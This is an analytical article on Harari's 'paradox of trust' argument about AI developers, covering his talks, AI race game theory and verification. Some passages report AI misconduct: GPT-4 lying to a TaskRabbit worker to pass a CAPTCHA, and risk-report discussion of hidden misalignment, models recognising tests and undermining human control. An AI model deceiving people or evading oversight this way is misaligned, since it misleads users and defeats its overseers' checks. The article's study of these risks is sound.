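# Yuval Noah Harari's "paradox of trust" argument about AI leaders

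## Who Harari is and how he first made the argument in 2024

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that the people building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are rushing because they cannot trust their human rivals, yet they expect to be able to trust the superintelligent AI they are building. He calls this the "paradox of trust".

Harari is an Israeli historian with a doctorate from Oxford. He teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and holds a research fellowship at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His books, the best known of which is *Sapiens*, have sold 45 million copies in 65 languages, according to the Commonwealth Club's announcement of one of his talks, *Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin* (2024). Although he is not a computer scientist, he has an audience among technology executives, and his argument draws on what he says some of them have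 told him.

In much of his work, Harari argues that humans dominate the planet because they can cooperate in their millions with people they will never meet, while chimpanzees cooperate only in groups of a few dozen, perhaps a hundred. He told Edwards (2024), in an interview for the International Monetary Fund, that cooperation on this scale depends on trust, and that strangers come to trust each other by believing the same stories. He calls money the most successful story ever told, since a stranger will hand over bread for a worthless piece of paper because everyone believes the same thing about the paper. On this view, a failure of trust between people is about the most serious thing that can go wrong with a society, which helps explain why he looks for one behind the rush to build AI.

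In September 2024 he published *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. The book presents AI as an agent that learns, decides and invents by itself, and every earlier technology as a tool. An atom bomb, for example, cannot choose which city to destroy. On the book tour he used the example of a coffee machine. A machine that makes coffee at the press of a button is merely automatic. It becomes an AI if it studies its owner for weeks, predicts that they want an espresso and makes one unprompted, and all the more so if it then offers a new drink it has invented. "If you can anticipate everything they will do, then it is not AI," he told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview for the magazine *Noema*. This definition matters later in his argument, because anyone who accepts it has agreed that an AI's behavior is partly unpredictable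 before the question of trust comes up.

His evidence that this already matters comes from social media. Companies gave their recommendation algorithms the goal of keeping users on the platform longer. Through trial and error, the algorithms learned to promote hatred and fear because these worked best, though nobody at the companies had set out to spread either. Harari treats this as an early alignment failure in very primitive systems. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. He worries more about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. He often compares the chatbots of 2024 to amoebas, and says that because digital evolution is far faster than organic evolution, people may meet the AI equivalent of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* around 2040 or 2050. Meanwhile, companies and countries are competing to build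 the most capable systems first, in what is called the AI race.

In March 2023, Harari signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The pause never happened. When the Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary reminded him of the letter in October 2024, he replied that nobody had expected a pause and called the letter "a PR trick." The exchange appears in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, a transcript of a public conversation between Harari and the technologist Aza Raskin. Raskin gave the letter more credit, saying that people were not talking about the risks of AI before it, and that it cleared the way for a later statement in which many AI leaders ranked those risks with pandemics and nuclear war. Harari's remark broadly fits his argument, since rivals who distrust one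 another cannot manage a joint pause.

### September 2024: the first answer alone

Harari's argument combines two replies that he attributes to AI leaders. They say they are rushing because they cannot trust their competitors to slow down, yet they also say they could trust the superintelligence they are developing. Early in the *Nexus* tour, Harari described only the first reply.

The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Harari what people such as Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said when Harari raised the dangers with them, and whether he trusted them. Harari did not answer the question about trust. "Most of them are afraid," he said, according to The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, a third-party transcript that contains some errors. He said that they understand the destructive potential of their work better than anybody, and that each tells the same story.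 Each says that he is a good guy who worries about the technology, but that the others are bad and lack his sense of responsibility. It would be terrible for humanity if they got there first, the story goes, "so I must be the one who creates it first". Harari thought they were sincere to some extent.

Sorkin did not ask what the AI leaders expected of the AI itself, and Harari did not say. He came closest when he imagined each leader pledging to "at least do my best to keep it under control". A developer can promise that without trusting the machine, so the leaders are asking here for trust in themselves. Harari also gave them another motive, which the two-answer form of the argument leaves out. He saw extreme pride in people who believe they are doing the most important thing in the history of life, starting inorganic evolution after four billion years of organic evolution. Such pride would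 keep a leader racing even if every competitor were perfectly trustworthy.

The conversation almost certainly took place on Sunday 8 September 2024 at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York. The transcript gives no date or venue, but the 92nd Street Y's programme page, *Yuval Noah Harari in Conversation with Andrew Ross Sorkin*, lists them on stage that evening. Sorkin also mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg had spoken "a couple of weeks ago" about suppressing information during the pandemic, which fits the date of Zuckerberg's letter to Congress on the subject, 26 August.

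Eight days later, in Washington, Harari made some of the points behind the other half of the argument. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked him whether engineers might weight an AI's training towards love and compassion. Harari was doubtful, saying that Christianity called itself the religion of love but led to crusades and the Inquisition, and that Marxism began with equality but ended with the gulags. He said that starting with good values guarantees nothing, and that what matters is a mechanism for finding and correcting mistakes. He would give an AI developer the same advice he would have given Lenin in 1917, which is to assume from the start that the project will go wrong somewhere. He also said, "I don't know how to train AIs. This is not my field," according to the machine transcript in a blog post, ouchaku (2024), *Yuval Harari : 情報の摂取制限(ダイエット)が必要だ。"The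 Atlantic"を読め*.

That evening he also warned that the people building AI believe they are leading the world to utopia, and that this belief lets them justify almost any sacrifice. By mid-September he had said that leaders race because they distrust their rivals, and that nobody should trust an AI just because its makers have good intentions. He had not yet contrasted the two claims, at least in these two talks.

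### October 2024: "the key paradox"

Harari made the argument on 3 October 2024, in a conversation with Raskin. The Commonwealth Club, a Californian forum for public talks, held the event at Santa Clara University with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Raskin co-founded to change the incentives behind technology. Ghaffary, who moderated, asked what to make of the AI companies' race towards superintelligence.

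Harari began by saying that humans adapt well but need time, and that AI does not move at a human pace. He said most of the people leading the AI revolution agree, "maybe after an hour or two of discussion", that it would be good to slow down. But they tell him that while they are the good guys and would like to slow down, their competitors, in another corporation or across the ocean, will not. The competitors tell him the same. Harari said "the key paradox of the whole AI revolution" is that the people who say they cannot trust other humans think they would be able to trust the AIs. When asked how anyone can trust these new intelligences, they say, "Oh, we think we can figure that out."

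"We think we can figure that out" is weaker than the "yes" to which the argument later reduces it. It is a forecast that alignment research will succeed in time, and a leader could make it while trusting no AI system that exists today. Harari keeps the conditional ("would be able to") in his own explanation, but much of the force of the word "paradox" comes from reading the answer as trust already given.

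Later in the evening he gave reasons for doubting both answers. He doubted the second because companies can test a product only in a narrow sense. A laboratory cannot show what will happen once millions of people, political parties and armies use it, and history cannot be rerun as an experiment. He answered the first with a precedent. In the nineteenth century, he said, industrial countries believed they needed empires, since a competitor who controlled the raw materials and markets could block and destroy them. Even Belgium built one in the Congo. Hundreds of millions of people suffered before it became clear that an industrial society can do without an empire. The precedent shows that fear of rivals can lead a whole generation of states into a mistake, but it does not establish that AI developers are making one now. A developer could fairly reply that some nineteenth-century rivals really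 were dangerous.

Directly after Harari described the paradox, Ghaffary asked Raskin who we should trust if we shouldn't trust the AI. Raskin's answer was more or less nobody. He said that if one could go back through history and give a single group "a trillion times more power" than any other, no religion or government could be trusted with it. The way out, he proposed, is for the fear that everyone loses to become greater than each party's fear of losing to a rival. Until then, everyone will keep building AI because they think somebody else will build it anyway. He did not make this change sound easy. By his figure, a barrel of oil is worth 25,000 hours of physical labour, and AI stands to do for thinking what oil did for physical labour. He blamed the poor results of the Paris climate agreement on the same cause, an economy in which competition depends on both physical and mental labour.

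Harari complains that leaders trust the wrong party. Raskin's reply raises a different problem, which would remain even if the AI obeyed its makers perfectly, because the makers would then hold the power. His remedy requires rivals to share a fear, which they can do without trusting one another.

Two podcast interviews from the same tour also contain both halves of the argument, though the second answer differs between them. On Rich Roll's podcast, in an episode of 28 October 2024 that appears in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), Harari said he had heard the first answer from entrepreneurs, tycoons and politicians in the United States, China and Europe. He reported them as saying of AI that "we've figured out how to make sure that the AI will be trustworthy". In the Santa Clara version they only hoped to do this. The claim to have already done it would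 be far easier to attack if anyone had made it in public. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Harari raised the challenge himself, asking "where is the guarantee we can trust the AI"? He accused the leaders of trusting a future AI T. rex more than they trust the Chinese. When Harbinger joked that it would be our T. rex, Harari said the leaders had told him just that, and that they would design it to be friendly.

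These differences suggest that he was summarizing his impression of many conversations, not quoting one. He did not name anyone who gave either answer, so the public record is the only way to check whether actual leaders give both.

It is uncertain when Harbinger and Roll recorded their interviews with Harari. Both men spoke to him in Los Angeles, where he appeared on stage on 29 September (Live Talks Los Angeles, *Yuval Noah Harari in conversation with Larry Wilmore*, 2024), so either interview could be a few days older than the Santa Clara event. The earliest full version of the argument with a firm date is from 3 October, but an older one may well exist. The argument does not seem to come from *Nexus*. Harari discusses the race between states and the difficulty of alignment there, but as separate problems, and he did not pair the two answers when he talked about the book with Gardels or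 Edwards. He seems to have arrived at the point by talking to audiences.

The Roll interview also has the fullest account of what he wanted instead. Humans, he said, have a good record of overcoming distrust of one another. People once lived in bands of a couple of dozen, and now hundreds of millions of citizens of one country rely on strangers for food and safety. Institutions such as courts, newspapers and universities made this possible, but they took a long time to build. Trust between the United States and China, or between Israel and Iran, might develop the same way, but an AI race doesn't allow enough time for it. When Harbinger asked him for a message that people would read in a thousand years, Harari chose "Make sure you are solving the right problems", and explained that the cleverest people alive ought to work on trust between humans before they work on super AIs. He argued for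 the same order of priorities in Tokyo the following March, in Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025).

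## The 2025 speeches and interviews, and how the argument spread

In March 2025 Harari spent eleven days promoting *Nexus* in Japan, South Korea and China. During the trip he developed an observation from his 2024 interviews into a standard passage in which he reports how AI leaders answer two questions he asks them. The name "paradox of trust" seems to date from then.

### Tokyo and Seoul

On 16 March, Harari spoke to about 200 people at Keio University in Tokyo. Kohei Ito, the university's president and a physicist who specializes in quantum computing, asked why AI now worried him more than nuclear war or biotechnology. Harari's answer was partly about speed. When he wrote *Homo Deus* ten years earlier, he thought advanced AI might be hundreds of years away. Now people at American and Chinese companies were telling him they could have artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable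 as a person at all kinds of tasks, within five years or even one.

He said he puts his two questions to people from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. He did not give their names or positions, and he is no more specific in the other 2025 versions. A person from Tencent might be its chief executive or an engineer he met at a conference. He also did not say which company's people gave which answer. According to Keio University, he said that some of them want to slow down but can't, because their competitors would win and the most ruthless would rule the world. When he asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, they answer "Yes."

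Harari also gave the Tokyo audience some of his best evidence that hostile states can learn restraint. For most of history, he said, rulers spent more than half their budgets on their armies. By the early twenty-first century, the average government spent 6 or 7 percent on its military and about 10 percent on health care, largely because of a postwar taboo on strong countries conquering weak ones. This is more relevant to an AI race than his usual example of strangers who grow our food, because people can buy rice from a rival country's farmers without trusting its government to show restraint. But he described this restraint as ending. Military spending was rising again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and he felt that any chance of a global agreement on the risks of AI had "evaporated" since the last American election. By his own account, the trust he wanted people to build first was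 becoming harder to build.

Answering a student's question, Harari applied the same pattern to money. He said that people who distrust dollars but trust bitcoin trust algorithms more than humans. The example shows that he sees the AI leaders' preference as part of a wider shift. But bitcoin's software does not learn or change by itself, so under his definition it is closer to the automatic coffee machine than to an AI.

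Four days later, Harari held a press conference in Seoul. Park (2025) covered it for the *Korea Herald* under the headline *Historian Yuval Harari warns of paradox of trust behind AI race*. In Park's paraphrase, AI leaders increasingly distrust each other yet place immense trust in "the technology itself". This claim is looser than the one Harari made in Tokyo, because an executive might trust today's chatbots to draft a contract without having a settled view about superintelligence.

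### The Beijing speech

Harari gave the fullest version of his argument on 24 March at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting where senior Chinese officials talk with foreign executives and scholars. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能普惠包容发展专题研讨会* (2025), the organizer's summary of a session on inclusive AI, the other keynote speaker was Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration. Liu described plans to supply AI developers with more high-quality data and build a national computing network, while also working on safety. Harari argued that this work was being done in the wrong order.

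In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, Harari asked what AI is, what makes it dangerous and how humanity can flourish alongside it. He began with the definition and the coffee machine example from *Nexus*, then added that AI is alien, meaning that its intelligence is neither human nor organic. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that human players had not thought of in thousands of years. He concluded that AI is "an alien agent and therefore unpredictable and untrustworthy".

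He then said that he routinely asks the people who lead the development of AI two questions. The first is why they are moving so fast despite the huge risks. Almost all of them, he said, reply that they see the dangers and would prefer to take care and invest more in safety, but that if they slow down and their competitors don't, the most ruthless people will dominate the world. The second is whether they think they could trust the superintelligent AIs they are developing, and he said the same people assure him that they can.

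To show why this is a mistake, he compared what people know about each other with what they know about AI. Humans have thousands of years of experience with one another, and they understand a good deal about human psychology, the craving for power and the forces that keep it in check. They have almost no experience with AI. They have built only the first prototypes, and even these can lie, manipulate and adopt goals that their developers did not foresee. Nobody knows what will happen when millions of superintelligent agents interact with millions of people, and how the agents will interact with one another is even harder to predict. The contrast is fair but incomplete. People also have long experience of rivals who broke their word, so a leader who refuses to trust a competitor may be drawing on the same knowledge that Harari recommends.

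He also repeated his point about how far human trust has come since people lived in small bands, this time using China's 1.4 billion citizens as his example. Harari conceded that the problem of human trust is far from solved, but said we at least understand it. He did not go into the institutions behind this progress, such as the courts and newspapers he had credited on Rich Roll's podcast. Discussing them would have helped his case, because they let people deal safely with strangers whose character they don't know.

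To the objection that people can design these systems to be safe, Harari replied that AI, as he defines it, learns and changes by itself. However its makers designed it, he said, it can go on to change in radical and unpredictable ways. This is the most important step in the speech, but it proves less than he needs, because a system can pursue a goal in unpredictable ways while the goal itself stays predictable. AlphaGo learned and invented moves that astonished experts, but it never did anything except play Go. For the more worrying possibility, that an AI's goals change unpredictably, Harari relied on his remark about primitive AIs that adopt unforeseen goals, and he gave no examples.

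He then asked his audience to imagine that spaceships full of highly intelligent aliens will land on Earth by 2030. The aliens might be friendly and help to cure cancer, but most people can see that it would be dangerous to stake the future on their goodwill. He said that relying on AI agents to remain "our obedient servants" is the same kind of gamble. The comparison conveys how little anyone knows about minds that do not yet exist. It also leaves out most of what an AI developer would want to discuss, since humans would not have built or trained the aliens, or been able to test one before they arrived.

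His remedy was to build more trust between humans before developing superintelligence. He said humans can control AI if they work together, but AI will control them if they fight one another. He made the case mostly in general terms. He compared trust to breathing, in which the body takes in air and gives it back, and reminded his hosts that China gave the world tea, gunpowder and printing and received Buddhism, Marxism and football. He proposed no treaty, inspections or new institution, so a Chinese official or American executive who fully agreed with him would not have known what to do first, or how to tell whether the other side was doing it too.

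### Later versions in print

WIRED published an interview with Harari by Michiaki Matsushima on 1 April. In the passage with the two questions, Harari says that nearly all the leaders explain their rush much as he had described in his Beijing speech, yet say yes when asked whether "we" can trust the superintelligence they are developing. He calls this "almost insane", much stronger language than he used in Beijing a week earlier. The passage soon appeared elsewhere, including in *Yuval Noah Harari on Artificial Intelligence* (Myszka, 2025), a post on a Polish university's website that quotes it at length.

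The WIRED interview also contains a different definition of the paradox, as a rush to build AI "that we do not fully trust". This could be true, but it is hard to reconcile with Harari's claim that the same leaders distrust humans and say yes when asked whether they trust AI. If "we" includes the people building the AI, they are going ahead despite their doubts, which may be reckless but is no longer the contradiction Harari described. If "we" means everyone else, the definition is about the public's distrust of what a few companies are making.

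The Korean version appeared as *Historian Yuval Noah Harari* in the May/June 2025 issue of Morning Calm, Korean Air's magazine. The interviewer, evolutionary biologist Dayk Jang, doubted that AI sets its own goals yet. They probably spoke during the March visit, since the introduction presents Harari as newly back in Korea after eight years. Harari used the phrase "paradox of trust" and gave both answers. He also said that technology entrepreneurs are neither evil nor enemies, and that they too are afraid. Unlike in the Beijing speech, he added that an AI created and trained on a foundation of trust between humans will be the only kind we can truly depend on.

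In another interview, at a summit for chief executives, he explained why human conduct might matter to an AI. In the edited excerpts, which The Wall Street Journal published on 29 June as *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*, he compared AI to a child. Children copy what their parents do and pay much less attention to what they are told. Likewise, an AI taught not to lie will still copy the powerful people it sees lying. On this account, trust between humans both slows the race and gives AI a better example. But Harari also said that a child may horrify its parents however well they raise it, and that the same is true of AI. If so, a trusting society could not depend on its AI either, though it might have better odds.

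The *Journal* excerpts do not contain the paradox itself, since they include nothing about leaders trusting their AI. Harari told the executives that companies and countries are in an arms race, afraid that rivals who don't slow down will take over the world. He gave this as his own description, not as a report of a conversation. He may have made the point about trust in a part of the interview that the editors cut.

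### How the wording changed

| Version | Who says they cannot slow down | What they say about trusting the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, October 2024 | "most of them", after an hour or two | "we think we can figure that out" |
| Tokyo, 16 March 2025 | "some people" | "Yes" |
| Beijing, 24 March 2025 | "almost all of them" | they "assure" him that they can |
| WIRED, 1 April 2025 | "nearly all of them" | "Yes" |
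| Morning Calm, May/June 2025 | everyone he asks, "without fail" | they can |
| The Wall Street Journal, June 2025 | nobody; Harari describes the race himself | nothing |

In Harari's retellings, the AI leaders' reply about trusting AI changed from a hope to an unqualified yes. The change was not perfectly steady, because on Rich Roll's podcast in October 2024 he had already said the leaders claimed to have solved the problem. But every version from spring 2025 that includes the reply gives it without qualification. AI leaders may have become more confident over the winter, but it seems likelier that Harari shortened a long, qualified answer as he retold it, as most speakers do with a story that audiences like.

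Even the Beijing speech is inconsistent on this point. Harari introduces the paradox by saying that some people "believe that we should trust the AIs". A minute later, he says the leaders assure him that they can trust AIs. In his conclusion, they only "hope it would be easier to trust the AIs", and he says they may be making a very big mistake. This last version is closest to what he reported at Santa Clara, and it is the most plausible for people who spend money on safety research. It is also the least paradoxical, because anyone can hope to solve a technical problem while doubting that a competitor will keep a promise.

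The number of people who give the first answer also varies, from some to all. Such small differences may come from editors and translators, so they should not carry much weight. The two-question format matters more because it makes the argument sound like a survey. But Harari does not say how many people he asked, when he asked them, or whether anyone said no to the second question.

### What others made of it

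The video of the Beijing speech is titled *AI and the paradox of trust*, and a full transcript appears on the website Scraps from the Loft. The video's description already changes the argument by leaving out the leaders' claim that they can trust the AI they are building. In the description, most of those in the race agree that caution would be better but warn that the most ruthless will win. It then asks how people who fail to trust one another could trust "an unknown alien intelligence". Without the leaders' claim, the argument is that anyone who finds humans hard to trust has even more reason to be wary of an alien mind. This version does not depend on what any executive told Harari, so the public record cannot refute it, but it also does not show anyone contradicting themselves.

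Harari did some of this broadening himself. Two days after the forum, he said at Peking University that it was extremely scary that "people who lose trust in other humans" imagine they can trust an alien superintelligence. On its own, the quotation could describe a lonely teenager with a chatbot as well as the head of an AI laboratory. But Peking University's *Boom or doom* (2025) connects it to AI leaders, whom it describes as rushing blindly to beat the competition.

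The Chinese summary by the forum's organizer, the China Development Research Foundation, is milder than the speech. In it, Harari questions "experts" in AI, a group that could include academics with no part in the race. He says a slow developer's competitors might win the AI contest, but the summary omits his references to ruthless people dominating the world and to an alien landing. It also adds a compliment that is not in the English transcript. Harari had praised China for exchanging ideas with other countries for thousands of years, and in the summary he also credits it with building mechanisms of trust and so achieving long and stable development.

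The Korean web portal Daum republished the *Korea Herald* story with an automated summary at the top. The summary consists of two quotations, one about AI weapons and one about the job market, and omits the paradox of trust, which is the subject of Park's headline. The WIRED excerpt preserves more of the argument because Myszka reproduces both questions, with one garbled phrase, and adds almost nothing. He illustrated Harari's warning about alien intelligence with a picture of an "Alien AI" that he generated with Google's Gemini.

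A Taiwanese blog post from July 2026 shows how details drift over a longer period. *AI 與人類信任危機* (robertyjlai, 2026) summarizes the Keio talk but dates it to the end of May 2025, more than two months after it took place. In the post, the people from four companies become the heads of those companies, leading politicians join them, and their yes becomes extremely emphatic. The post also has Harari describing the paradox as on the verge of madness, which is close to his language in WIRED but absent from Keio's account of the exchange. The blogger may have worked from a recording or combined two sources. The change from employees to chief executives matters most, because it makes the claim look like one that anybody could check against the public statements of a few famous people. The page showed 126 views and no comments.

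These copies show that the argument spread to several languages and that people were still using it more than a year later. They are little evidence of how many people it persuaded. They also add no evidence that AI leaders really give both answers, because every version goes back to Harari's account of private conversations.

Harari does not always lead with the argument now. On 5 October 2026 he appeared with the journalist Maria Ressa before a full house at the Union Chapel in London. The Nerve's edited extract, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), includes neither question. He said he did not want to stop AI, which could do a lot of good in medicine and transport, but he called the race to superintelligence "ideological, almost religious". If that is what drives the race, better relations between rivals would not be enough to end it. He also said that there is no known case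 of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and gave chickens and humans as an example. In Beijing he had told his audience that humans could control AI if they worked together, but this comparison suggests that cooperation would not be enough.

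## Whether it is inconsistent to distrust rivals and trust one's own AI

Few people have challenged the paradox of trust directly. Two of Harari's interviewers from the spring of 2025 came closest.

For WIRED, Michiaki Matsushima asked Harari about libertarians who trust superintelligence more than they trust humans. Their position is consistent, because they can argue that powerful people have always abused their power, a claim Harari's own books amply support, and that they would rather risk trusting a machine. The best reply is his point in Beijing that people know far more about one another than about AI. That point alone shows only that AI is an unknown, which might still be better than a tyrant. The reply is stronger when combined with his remark to Sorkin in 2024, in The Singju Post's transcript, that the great advantage of democracy is that it corrects itself. Voters can replace a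 governing party after a few years, but they may not be able to replace a superintelligence.

The other interviewer, Dayk Jang, doubted that AI is an agent at all. In Morning Calm he pointed out that people are free to reject a recommendation, and that an AI may find the best means to a goal but does not yet set the goal. Harari answered that recommendations are powerful in themselves, since drivers in Seoul who used to learn their routes now follow an app with little thought. This shows that the app has influence but not that it is an agent, because it can direct the traffic of a whole city while only looking for the fastest route.

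*Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, a newsletter from the technology vendor Electe, makes much the same objection at greater length. It answers Harari by name but does not discuss the paradox. It argues that a recommendation algorithm promotes outrage because engineers selected it to keep people on a platform that sells their attention, and that calling the algorithm an agent excuses the people who chose its goal. Harari could accept most of this. In his own account of social media, companies also chose the goal, but the algorithms reached it in a way nobody had asked for.

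Harari had a better answer to Jang in a story he told Sorkin. In a test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it turned to a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. "Nobody told it to lie," Harari said. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 broadly supports him. According to the card, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, ran the test. When the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The card mentions no instruction to lie. Harari left out the card's finding that the early versions the group tested were ineffective at acquiring resources and copying themselves without help. He was also wrong to say that GPT-4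 learned to lie by interacting with the world, since it had learned mainly from text written by people, which contains many lies.

Jang is right that GPT-4's goal came from the testers. But the model itself chose to lie to achieve it, and that matters more for trust. An employer would not trust a worker who lies to customers to get a job done, even if the worker never sets their own goals.

### Racing without trusting the AI

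A developer can have good reason to race without trusting the AI, though the rush looks absurd in Harari's telling because the people in it say they trust what they are rushing to build. Suppose that companies A and B can each develop AI slowly or fast. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The chance of a disaster, which is worth 0 to both companies, is 5 percent if both go slowly, 15 percent if only one goes fast and 20 percent if both do. Otherwise, the result is worth 100 to A if A leads, 70 if they share the lead and 40 if B leads. If both go slowly, A can expect 95 percent of 70, or 66.5. The table gives the other values, along with a second set in which A rates a shared lead at 90 and B's lead at 80.

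| Who goes fast | Chance of disaster | Value to A if it fears B's lead | Value to A if it fears B's lead less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 66.5 | 85.5 |
| Only A | 15% | 85 | 85 |
| Only B | 15% | 34 | 68 |
| Both | 20% | 56 | 72 |

With the first set of values, A does better by going fast whatever B does. If B is slow, A gets 85 instead of 66.5, and if B is fast, A gets 56 instead of 34. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 56, although each would get 66.5 if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the real companies.

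In this example, Company A races even though it does not trust its AI and expects a one in five chance of disaster. If B were already racing, A would join in even if it thought this would raise the chance of disaster to 50 percent, because a 50 percent chance of 70 is worth 35, slightly more than the 34 it would get by staying slow. A leader could therefore honestly tell Harari that they are racing because they distrust their rivals, and also that they do not trust their own AI, without contradiction.

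Harari's best reply is that the leaders he spoke to said yes when he asked whether they could trust their AI. He could add that fear of a rival makes little sense unless somebody will be able to control the AI. The ruthless people in the leaders' first answer could dominate the world only with an AI that obeyed them. Suppose A comes to believe that fast development by anyone ends in disaster nine times out of ten. Leading alone is then worth 10 to A, and letting B lead alone is worth 4. The gap between the two shrinks from 51 points to 6, and A has no reason to break a mutual slowdown worth 66.5. The leaders' two answers therefore support each other, because a leader who expects superintelligence to obey its makers has the most to fear from a rival who gets it first. The leaders are not being inconsistent, but if they are wrong about control, they lose much of their reason for rushing.

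In the second set of values, A trusts B more and thinks B would use a lead almost as well as A would. If B goes slowly, A gets 85.5 by going slowly too and 85 by racing, so neither company gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. But the margin is only half a point, and a mutual race is also stable, because A gets 72 by racing against a fast B and 68 by going slowly. A should therefore go slowly only if it is at least 89 percent sure that B will.

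The example involves two kinds of trust. One is confidence that a rival will keep its word and slow down. With the first set of values, this confidence would achieve nothing, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not. The other is confidence that the rival would behave decently if it won, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which keeping one's word is advantageous. The leaders Harari describes lack this second kind, since they say they fear that the most ruthless people will win. The example counts against his charge of contradiction but supports his remedy, provided the remedy includes both kinds of trust.

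Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar result in *Racing to the Precipice* (*AI & Society*, 2016). In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A higher s makes disaster less likely. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Every team's payoff is 0 if disaster occurs. Any team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, but that encourages the others to cut theirs. The paper found that more enmity between teams can increase the danger, as Harari would expect. It also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, which he might not expect. A team that sees a rival just behind it has a strong reason to drop its precautions.

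All of this depends on how bad a disaster would be. In the example, a disaster is only 40 points worse for A than a victory for B. If the disaster is human extinction, a company might rate it at −500. Going slowly is then better for A whatever B does, even with the first set of values. If B goes slowly, A gets 41.5 by going slowly and 10 by racing, and if B races, A loses 41 by going slowly and 44 by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants racers key parts of their worldview, including that racing is right if it serves the national interest, but argues that their case still faces severe challenges.

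But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players keep going however large the catastrophe would be. Both results can be right, because the outcome depends on whether one party's restraint makes everyone safer. In the example it does, since each fast company adds to the risk. If A thought disaster was just as likely with B racing alone as with both racing, the size of the disaster would not affect A's choice, and only the prize would matter. A leader who says "somebody else will build it anyway" is making that assumption, which deserves at least as much scrutiny as the claim to trust AI.

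### A machine one has built and a rival one has not

Trusting an AI is also different from trusting a competitor. A rival company's interests are known to conflict with the developer's, while an AI has whatever aims its training gives it. Developers can choose what their AI learns from, test it in thousands of staged situations and study its internal workings, none of which they can do with the head of another company. If alignment research succeeds, the argument goes, they could trust their AI more than any competitor without applying a double standard.

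Harari's point that AI changes by itself limits what such work can show. Good test results today are evidence about the system tested, but the leaders' second answer is about a future superintelligence, which would be a very different system.

The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to justify this kind of trust. It makes eight claims about the danger that the company's Claude models would behave unsafely in high-stakes settings because their goals had gone wrong. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment the company has missed is very unlikely to affect all their behavior, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company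 believes and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they get bigger. It includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, though this is of limited use in deciding whether to trust Claude. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company has raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

An outside review came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and grew out of the team that ran the GPT-4 test. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, though only as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",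 and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

This weakens the second answer, because superintelligence would by definition not have limited capabilities. The main reason for thinking today's models safe will disappear as they improve, and safety will have to depend on alignment instead. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. A leader can still hope that alignment will work, but an unqualified yes goes well beyond the evidence.

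### Checking instead of trusting

Harari's remedy puts trust between humans first, but rivals have made agreements without trusting each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Neither relied on the other's word, and the treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. Checking by inspection or measurement that a rival is keeping an agreement is called verification.

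Verification can change the race even if it is imperfect and A and B still fear each other. Under the first set of values, keeping an agreement to go slowly is worth 66.5 to A. If A secretly speeds up, it gets 85 when nobody notices, but only 56 when inspectors catch it early and B starts racing too. A therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it expects inspectors to catch cheating more than about 64 percent of the time.

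An AI agreement could limit how much computing power anyone uses to train a model, and inspectors could enforce the limit by tracking advanced chips and checking what they are used for. Research would be harder to monitor, because inspectors can't count ideas for training AI with far less computing power the way they can count missiles. An agreement would probably have to restrict some research too, and that part would be easier to break in secret. Armstrong and his co-authors' finding about information also suggests that inspectors should show that a rival is keeping to the limit without revealing how close it is to winning.

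Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, mainly because nobody can yet measure whether an AI is safe. Counting chips does not require that measurement, however, so a pause can be verified before anyone can verify that an AI is safe. This is a reason to negotiate over computing power first. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had asked the United States government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary.

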